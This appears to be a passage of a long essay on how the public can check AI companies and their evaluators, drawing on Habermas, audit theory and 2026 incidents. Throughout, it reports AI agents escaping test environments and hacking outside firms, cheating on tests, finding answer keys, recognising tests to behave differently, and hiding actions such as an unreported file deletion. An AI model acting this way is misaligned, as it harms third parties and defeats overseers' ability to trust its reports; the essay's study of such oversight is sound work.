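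*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would license "Independent Verification Organizations" to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Andrew Freedman is co-founder and chief executive of Fathom, which campaigns for such verifiers, so he has a direct interest in the bill. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University.

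Freedman and Hadfield's main evidence is a series of incidents disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to their test. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield argue that if the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered these events. This is persuasive for the Anthropic break-ins, which nobody had detected at the time, but less so for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. To uncover the Anthropic break-ins, a licensed verifier would have needed the test logs and a reason to read them, and an AAL-1 audit might well have included neither.

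### A test the public could not run

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave readers a good chance to judge an inspector. Zero Energy is a simulated company network. According to the abstract of the full report, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review and the testers had planted no way in. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

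Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. This result rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 78% on the network tested, but it cannot show how the model would do on a different one.

Members of the public could not have repeated the test, because the institute used versions of the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI does not offer those versions to ordinary customers. If the institute published the whole network, developers could train their models to beat it.

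Readers can still apply most of Goldman's tests. The institute disclosed its test conditions, including the missing safeguards, the absence of defenders and a setup error that gave the models a head start. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, and an inspector who wanted only to alarm people would have had reason to play them down. In September the institute had also reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so receiving access from OpenAI evidently did not stop it from publishing findings unwelcome to the company.

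Other experts broadly agreed. Irregular, a private evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular used different tests, so its result adds support, although OpenAI cooperated in that work too. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The centre had advised the institute on its harder test networks, so its reaction carries less weight as an independent opinion.

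The standard is harder for readers to assess. A model can reach OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is relevant to that condition, but it is a single simulated target with nobody defending it. The public also had no part in setting the threshold or deciding what should happen when a model crosses it.

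### Power's objection

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) is the classic warning about relying on inspectors. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how auditing had spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. Auditors can rarely check all the work an organisation does, so they check its internal controls. The organisation then puts effort into records that an auditor can inspect, whether or not the work improves. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures people, and when it fails, they tend to demand more audits.

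Two decades later, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power asked why auditing keeps expanding although academics and practitioners criticise it. His answer centres on the audit trail. Keeping the trail gradually shapes how an organisation works. An AI safety team, for example, might spend its time completing release checklists instead of looking for failures that nobody thought to list. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) presents his answer about the audit trail as a reply to critics of the original book.

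Brundage and colleagues accept that audits can become box-ticking. They would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose their own methods, change the scope when something looks wrong, and attack the system as a hostile outsider would. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could repeat an audit and withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after Enron.

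Adversarial testing is a convincing reply, because tidy paperwork would not have kept GPT-6.2 Astra out of Zero Energy. It works less well for questions about the company itself, such as whether managers overrule worried engineers, because auditors have to answer those largely from documents and interviews. The proposed oversight body is a weaker reply. Brundage and colleagues themselves report that the American board's inspections have repeatedly found box-ticking among financial auditors, and Power would expect people to ask for just this kind of extra layer of checking.

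### What the public must still see

People need different information to judge an inspector than to judge a model. They should know who chose and paid the inspector, what it asked to see, what the company refused to show, and whether the company could delay or edit the report. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor would confirm is fair. They would also let auditors treat an unjustified refusal as a bad sign. A forum could publish refusals in a standard list that readers could understand without technical knowledge.

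Inspectors have good reason to keep test questions secret, but they should explain what a secret test measures. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. Secret tests narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few. A simulation can only suggest what might happen in a real market, but this one is a reason not to treat secrecy as proof of a test's quality.

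Missed faults are the hardest part of an inspector's work to see. An oversight body could estimate how often inspectors miss them by giving inspectors a mix of ordinary models and models with planted faults, without saying which are which. Medical laboratories already take similar tests with prepared samples. Suppose one model in five has a certain fault, and an inspector finds 80% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a fault from 20% to about 5%. If the inspector finds only 40% of them, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 13%. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the published rates would probably overstate how many faults inspectors find, but they would at least allow comparisons between inspectors.

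People also need to hear about an inspector's own accidents. During a routine cyber test by the AI Security Institute in 2026, an AI agent took unauthorised actions involving GitHub, a real platform where programmers store code. The institute told GitHub and then published an incident report, in which it explained that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. In October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. GitHub could check the institute's account against its own records. Few of an inspector's mistakes leave such evidence with an outside organisation, which is a good reason to require inspectors by law to report them.

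## What outsiders can check when an AI system stays closed

GitHub could check an inspector's account of an accident because it had records of its own. Habermas's criteria of free questioning and openness to all take some such check for granted, as does La Font's principle that anyone may judge a painting on exhibition. An AI company sells the use of its model to the public but lets very few people examine it. Sceptics can turn this difference into an argument against copying the coffee house:

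1. In a debate about a novel, anyone could correct a critic, because anyone could look up the passage in dispute.
2. A customer of a closed model can use it but cannot look up how the company trained it, why it gave an answer or what else it would do.
3. A forum on AI risk can therefore admit everyone and allow every question, and the company will still be the only participant able to answer many of them.

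Customers do see the product, as a defender of open forums might point out, but each sees only a few hundred of a model's answers out of a practically unlimited number, whereas a reader who finishes *Pamela* has seen all of it. The dangerous answers may be very rare, or may appear only when the model can reach a company's network.

### Debates about things the public could not see

The argument proves too much, because earlier publics often debated things they could not examine. Londoners discussed Parliament for decades while it banned reports of its proceedings, and ministers kept state papers secret.

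In the early 1740s the *Gentleman's Magazine* got round the ban on reporting parliamentary debates by printing "Debates in the Senate of Lilliput", many of which Samuel Johnson wrote. According to his biographer James Boswell, Johnson sometimes had nothing to work from but the speakers' names and the sides they had taken. Many readers believed the speeches were genuine, and Johnson said he stopped writing them when he found this out.

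Jacques Necker's French budget of 1781 had a similar weakness. It showed a surplus of about 10 million livres, but covered only ordinary income and spending and left out most of the cost of the American war. Readers bought tens of thousands of copies but had no ledgers to check the figures against. Six years later another finance minister, Calonne, said the surplus had been a deficit, and the public could not tell who was right.

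People can debate what they cannot see, and public pressure eventually opened the parliamentary gallery to reporters. Until then, people outside Parliament made mistakes that they had no way of noticing. They still had some help that critics of a closed model lack. Hundreds of members from rival parties heard each speech, and any of them could tell a printer that he had it wrong, whereas the people who know a closed model best all work for the same company. A leaked state paper was in ordinary language, but a leaked model would be a file of many billions of numbers that nobody can simply read.

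A weaker form of the argument still holds. Outsiders can debate a closed model, but they need a way to catch mistakes without inspecting it, and whether they have one depends on the claim.

### Why companies keep models closed

Competition is the most obvious reason to keep a system closed. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer may want to hide, including a model's weights, design, training methods and training data. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in some detail but left GPT-4's out of its report on that model, citing "the competitive landscape". A confidentiality agreement can deal with this concern, since an evaluator has no wish to build a rival product. It helps less when a company hides its training data to avoid copyright claims, another incentive that Bucknall and colleagues list.

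AI companies have good reason to guard their models' weights, because thieves could misuse a stolen model and criminals would like a version without safeguards. Governments have kept information secret over such fears before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whole categories of nuclear information were "born secret", or classified by default until officials reviewed them, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*. But the risk of theft does little to justify secrecy about how many tests a company ran or when it learned of an accident.

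Cost keeps people from checking AI systems even where no one forbids it. The quickest successful break-in during the AI Security Institute's December test used about $50 of computing. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost $150,000, which OpenAI could easily afford but most university researchers could not. Free or subsidised access would remove this barrier, which is probably the easiest one to remove.

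The last obstacle would remain even if a company published everything, because even developers have limited insight into how their models work inside, as Tlaie and Farrell (2025) note in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. There is a parallel in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Although anyone could read the whole proof, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. He also reported that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for most of her career, found "alien craziness" in it.

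A proof is easier to check than a model, however, because software can confirm that each step follows even if nobody understands the whole. Nobody can check a model's honesty this way, because nobody knows how to state honesty as an exact property of the billions of numbers that make up the model.

### What each kind of access can show

A tester with an ordinary account can send inputs and read outputs. One transcript is enough to show that a model can do something, such as lie about a source. Showing that it doesn't do something is much harder. If 3,000 independent runs contain no lie, the true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A model that answers a million such prompts a day could still lie up to about a thousand times. The 0.1% limit also doesn't cover kinds of prompts that the tester never thought of.

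A company can make such tests more informative without opening the model. It can show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which saves the tester from repeating a question hundreds of times. Companies hesitate to share these probabilities because outsiders can use them to work out parts of the model's design. Evaluators also want a version without safeguards, because otherwise they cannot tell a model that lacks a dangerous ability from one that refuses to use it.

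A tester with access to a model's internals can look for the causes of its behaviour. Even partial access might show the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers can find a pattern of activations that goes with some concept, strengthen or suppress it, and see whether the model's answers change. They can also look for backdoors, hidden phrases that trigger bad behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which the tester can run any analysis on the model without getting a copy of its weights.

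The claim that looking inside a model could reveal harmful abilities regardless of how people use it seems too hopeful at present. Finding an internal pattern for "password" does not show that the model will steal one. Existing tools also explain only part of what happens inside a large model, so a search that finds no harmful abilities is weak evidence that the model has none.

Outsiders can also use training records to interpret test results. Researchers at Microsoft were impressed in 2023 that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the drawing looks less impressive if the training data included many TikZ animals, and people had posted a collection of them online. Without the records, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 worked out how to draw the animal or adapted an example. The records could also show that a developer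 had trained the model on the test questions. They are less useful for predicting what the model will do next, and the tester still has to trust the company to hand over all of them.

### A proof from a model nobody outside can use

Outsiders can check some claims without access to the AI system. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but they still differ only in the determinant's minus signs.

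The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute than the permanent. For a table with *n* rows, the determinant takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows only like a fixed power of *n*. The new theorem is that no method for the permanent can do this. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic proved the permanent needs at least roughly 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) operations, ignoring a constant in the exponent. This eventually exceeds any fixed power *n*^*k*, which equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*. OpenAI's proof gives the same kind of bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

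According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP. Outsiders cannot use that model, but they can check the proof without it. Anthropic and the other company that announced a proof the same day both supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) considers this a much higher standard of correctness than a mathematical journal would demand.

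Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that before people rely on such a check, someone has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper. A careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, is false because it allows zero as a value, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

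Somebody also has to run the code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the mathematician it asked to check the proof didn't have enough computer memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Borrowing the company's computer is slightly awkward for a checker, but anyone with a similar one can repeat the check. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran the code for the Riemann hypothesis proof within hours of the announcement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that two independently written checking programs accepted the proof.

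A stranger can now confirm a proof that very few people understand, which is more than anyone could do in Habermas's coffee houses. But the proof is evidence of one success, and it does not show how often the model failed, what the attempts cost, or how the model behaves when it has access to other people's computers.

### Cheating rates for models on sale

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent meant to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

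Anyone who pays for these models can test them with similar traps, so a badly wrong ranking would probably not last long. But Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does not publish its test items, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot check the exact numbers by rerunning the scenarios, or argue over whether a particular act was cheating.

Readers can still use simple arithmetic to judge how reliable the scores are. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the others would score 8%, which is Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore come from just two scenarios, and a slightly different choice of tasks might have closed it. A score of 62.8% can't be explained this way, because two scenarios can add at most 8 percentage points.

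Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that a second tester, the UK AI Security Institute, caught all five of the leading models it examined in July cheating in cybersecurity exercises. Most of them did not admit it when questioned. The tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so this supports the finding that cheating is common more than it supports Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan could invite the institute to run a sample of its private scenarios, and could publish old scenarios once it has replaced them.

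### Tests of models that nobody can buy

Before an AI model is released, outsiders cannot run even a crude test on it without the developer's consent. Evaluators work under voluntary agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues observe that a developer can back out if it dislikes an evaluator's terms.

The company may also change the model between the test and the release. It has a motive, since a cautious version would do well in safety tests and a more obliging one would please customers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a public label that reveals nothing about its design. This would take almost no effort, and a forum could reasonably refuse to discuss a test result that lacked a label. Someone would still have to verify that the label belonged to the model on sale.

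Once a model is on sale, other people can repeat many of the tests, but some models are never sold. Customers could not buy the version of Claude that proved VP ≠ VNP, and *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as internal to OpenAI.

Governments can add to this secrecy. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models. Taylor (2026) adds in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that a US executive order uses a classified test of hacking ability to define which models it covers. Citizens might then hear that a model had passed without being able to see the model, the questions or the pass mark. Frederick II thought private persons belonged in roughly this position. Taylor, who helped set up the government's AI testing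 centre and now runs an AI company, wants the centre to publish a separate set of tests alongside the classified ones.

### Break-ins by AI agents

The break-ins of 2026 are harder still to check, because they are past events and most of the records belong to the companies whose agents were responsible. In the *Science* editorial *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing that their research models had got into other organisations' systems. But he writes that nobody outside the companies could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

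Holz is right about reproducing the break-ins, but he overstates how hard they are to discover. According to Taylor, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion into its systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing. Other targets have disclosed incidents themselves. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from an outside evaluation probed the research organisation's site and impersonated staff.

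A target's own records can show that somebody got in, and when, but seldom which model did it, what instructions it had or where else it tried. Further details of the Hugging Face attack, including that the OpenAI agents had been communicating with one another, came out weeks afterwards. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood, eventually made an independent assessment of the attack, which METR published in late August (Wilson, 2026, *What I learned from cheating clankers*). Outside verification is therefore possible, at least after an event has become notorious.

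When the target of an AI system's breach doesn't notice it, the AI company decides when everyone else finds out. Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching its own records. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters even if little harm resulted, because officials who do not know about a breach have no reason to look for further damage.

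Nobody knows how many break-ins AI agents have carried out. A forum could make a rough estimate with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, by keeping separate lists of the incidents that companies disclose and those that targets report. Suppose companies disclose 20, targets report 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The companies have then disclosed half of the incidents that targets reported. If they disclosed half of all incidents, the total would be about 40, of which 15 are on neither list. This estimate would probably be too low, because clumsy break-ins are likely to end up on both lists and stealthy ones on neither.

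### When a model recognises the test

Tests are useful only if the model behaves in them much as it does elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models sometimes behave differently when tested. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that some web-research questions came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

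Models can suspect they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic used a tool that reads a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it, but experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research provide stronger evidence that it does. Their model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

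Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus the rate in normal use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and its developer accepts up to 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in normal use is 5 − (−20), or 25%, so the model seemed to pass but is far over the developer's limit.

Testers have to report results from artificial and realistic tests separately, because a single average would not show whether a model behaves differently in the two settings. With equal numbers of each test, a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average, 50%, as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Running more tests of the same kind would not expose the difference either.

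A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some claims more than others. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it is capable of doing so, whatever it suspected at the time. A measured rate of deception becomes less certain, and reassuring results lose the most reliability when they concern something a model might have reason to hide. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that thinks a network is simulated may attack it more readily than it would a real one. Readers therefore cannot assume that every model is worse than its test results.

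Outsiders with an ordinary account can partly measure how a model's behaviour depends on clues that a task is artificial. They give the model the same task in an artificial and a realistic form and ask independent raters whether they can tell the two apart. They then remove the clues one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues have so far applied their procedure only to published incidents. It will not work for a task that has no realistic version, and a model may notice clues that people miss.

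### Testing a model without seeing it

In an evaluation, the developer fears that someone will steal the model, and the evaluator fears that the developer will train on the questions. Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers. Some developers offer to keep no record of them, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and held back their fully private set.

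Taylor thinks that testers worry too much about secrecy. He notes that the encryption algorithms protecting US government systems are public, and that people trust them partly for that reason. Bucknall and colleagues give the opposite example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel. Volkswagen seems the closer comparison, because a developer who has seen the test questions can tune a model to them, whereas publishing a cipher does not weaken it. Taylor's argument is still a good reason to publish methods and old questions.

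A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads the encrypted questions. The chip decrypts them inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the scores and a signed record of which software it ran. Andrew Trask and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2024. It could run only benchmark tests, and the evaluator had to learn the model's design, though not its weights.

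Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer publish a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and then prove that the model with that fingerprint gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights. If customers' answers came with proofs for the same fingerprint, a company could not secretly swap models after a test. Producing such proofs for a large model takes far more computing than running the model. The two auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues review also let the developer see the whole audit, so they protect the model but not the auditor's questions.

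A neutral third party could hold both the model and the questions. This needs no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the third party. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's site, but think this is unfeasible for now.

Enclaves would help outsiders most in checking claims like Gray Swan's, because a second tester could run the private scenarios without leaking them. People would still have to trust the chip. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer running the test in its own data centre would have. Using an enclave also doesn't show whether the questions are good, whether the model recognised them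 as a test or whether the company has a more dangerous model that it never submitted.

Outsiders checking a break-in need records they can trust. A company could publish a fingerprint of each day's activity logs without revealing their contents. If investigators later obtained the logs, they could recompute the fingerprints and see whether anyone had altered a line. This would have been useful in Australia, where the government heard about the breach about three months late. The fingerprints would not help with anything the company had never logged.

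## Whether debate can be equal when AI companies hold the evidence

The company that keeps an AI agent's activity logs also decides who sees them, so anyone who needs those logs has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Habermas's first criterion was supposed to rule out this kind of pressure by requiring people in the coffee houses and salons to disregard money as well as rank. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, he wrote that "laws of the market were suspended as were laws of the state," though in practice some salon writers lived on pensions from their hostesses.

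An outside evaluator who annoys an AI company can lose access to the model, whereas a theatre critic who owed money to a playwright could still buy a ticket and see the play. Economic dependence therefore affects which findings exist, and a forum can do little about that by treating its participants equally.

### How companies can influence their critics

A developer that lets outside evaluators test an unreleased model can shorten the test, offer an early version or choose a different evaluator next time. Even if the developer never threatens to do any of this, an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to word its report gently, and this caution would be very hard to detect.

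Funding and publication terms can matter as much as access. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, with funding from OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and reported a record FrontierMath score. OpenAI had access to much of the test, though it had agreed not to train on the problems and Epoch AI held back a separate set. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the work, and Epoch AI later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

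AI companies also employ many of the people best able to criticise them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Ordinary hiring can create a milder pressure. In October 2025, a lead author of an index that scores AI companies on transparency took a job at Google, which the index covers. His colleagues disclosed the move, ended his involvement and had someone else review his work. They handled the conflict well, but other researchers who would like such a job may still hesitate to embarrass a potential employer.

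Finally, companies choose when to disclose. A developer usually publishes its system card on the day it releases the model, so critics can't read it before customers start using the product. After an accident the delay can be much longer, as it was with the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Readers could allow for these pressures if evaluation reports described them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked 20 reports on frontier systems that developers and outside evaluators published between 2023 and 2025. It scored each report on nine topics, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (an average of 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They averaged only 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on "integrity", which covers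 who chose the evaluators, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had.

Only three of the 20 reports, all by developers, addressed integrity, and they mostly described the terms for people in human comparison groups. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, scored zero on integrity.

These scores do not show that money changed any result. One expert interviewed by Staufer and colleagues blamed the missing information on lack of time and a belief that technical detail is enough to show quality. The scale is also crude, and it measures how much a report discloses, so a report could get full marks for explaining why nobody had reviewed it. The sample is small and ends in early 2025. But an evaluator could supply most of the missing information in one paragraph, and few rules require this. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that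 Staufer and colleagues examined, eight called for information about integrity and two for information about access.

### Changes that companies do not point out

Companies also control how they describe changes to their promises. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these frameworks from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of those developers. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of the changes, such as a changelog or a blog post. The other four were all by xAI, which had published no account of what it changed.

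Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 252 of 392 material changes (64%), the reader would not. The account hinted at 134 of these, for example by saying that procedures had changed without explaining how. It did not mention the other 118 (30% of all material changes).

| Revision | Material changes | Unclear or missing in the company's account | Missing entirely |
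|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second version leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. This is one of the changes missing from its 12-item changelog.

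Zhu reports that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. Companies' accounts left 70% of these changes unclear, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to slightly less than half, so it would be wrong to say that three quarters of all changes weaken safety. However, a new commitment does not necessarily make up for one that was weakened or removed.

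The study has other weaknesses. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were versions of Claude, which is awkward because Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the figures to 49% and 20%. Zhu does not compare the companies with other industries or accuse them of hiding anything deliberately.

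California's AI transparency law requires large developers to justify a material change to their frameworks within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a general description. Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also show what changed, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

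### A lower transparency score

The broadest measurement of what AI companies disclose is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures, on topics from training data to whistleblower policies. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 each.

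The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Only nine questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also notes that the criteria changed. A better sign of decline is that only seven companies agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 14 the year before. The index also counts disclosures about water use and organisation charts, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

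Two of the separate results are more useful to a forum on AI risk than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, whereas a report on its risks could help someone sue the company.

### What Habermas meant by refeudalisation

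Habermas spent the second half of his book on organisations that publish mainly what serves them. He distinguished critical publicity, in which people force a ruler to disclose decisions and then judge those decisions by argument, from manipulative publicity, in which an organisation promotes itself to win goodwill while the real bargaining happens in private.

Habermas thought the press had helped to turn one into the other. From the 1830s, advertising allowed newspapers to cut their prices and sell far more copies. Owners needed more capital and wanted a return on it, and editors who had once run their own journals became employees. Public relations followed in the early twentieth century. Habermas traced it to Ivy Lee, an American publicist who defended Standard Oil and the Pennsylvania Railroad against social reformers.

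Habermas worried more about public relations than about advertising. Advertising addresses people as customers, who can see that somebody wants to sell them something, whereas public relations addresses them as citizens and presents a private interest as everyone's. One textbook he cites recommended twenty ways of making news. If a campaign works, people feel that they have formed an opinion when they have only reacted to a display, like the crowds who once watched court festivities. Governments then copy the method and address citizens as consumers, which he considered refeudalisation in a more exact sense.

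Habermas's remedy was to require parties, interest groups and influential media to open their internal affairs to the public, including where their money came from and how they spent it. Rival organisations would also keep a check on one another.

### Whether safety documents are public relations

Some announcements about safety frameworks fit Habermas's description well. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold partly by AI that could speed up research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version mentions only "historical rates", which is vaguer, yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. People who read only the announcement would become more confident without learning that the threshold was now less specific.

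System cards fit it less well. The companies can fairly point out that they publish damaging findings nobody could have forced them to disclose. Anthropic, for example, reported reckless behaviour by Claude Mythos Preview and break-ins by its own agents. Such admissions can bring lawsuits and new regulation, so they are more believable than self-praise. In the transparency index, Anthropic and OpenAI were two of only three companies that published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

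Sceptics reply that a company warning about a dangerously powerful model is also advertising the model's power. That is plausible when a company says its model is too good at hacking to release, but it doesn't explain well why a company would admit that its agents had broken into strangers' computers by mistake.

A more serious problem is that companies choose which faults to disclose. If a company discloses ten, readers cannot tell whether it knows of ten or fifty. The voluntary disclosures are good evidence that system cards are more than display, and critics would know much less without them. But critics still depend on the company's willingness to keep disclosing, and OpenAI's change to its promise on outside access shows that a company can quietly weaken a commitment.

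### Findings announced on social media

In *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics* (2022, English translation 2023), Habermas argued that printing had made everyone a potential reader and that digital platforms now make everyone a potential author. It took centuries for most people to learn to read, and he expected learning to be an author to take time too. Newspapers select and check what they print, but platforms distribute users' writing without taking an editor's responsibility for it. Habermas feared that people would settle into circles that confirm their views and treat those circles as the whole public. He wanted the law to hold platforms responsible for the content they spread.

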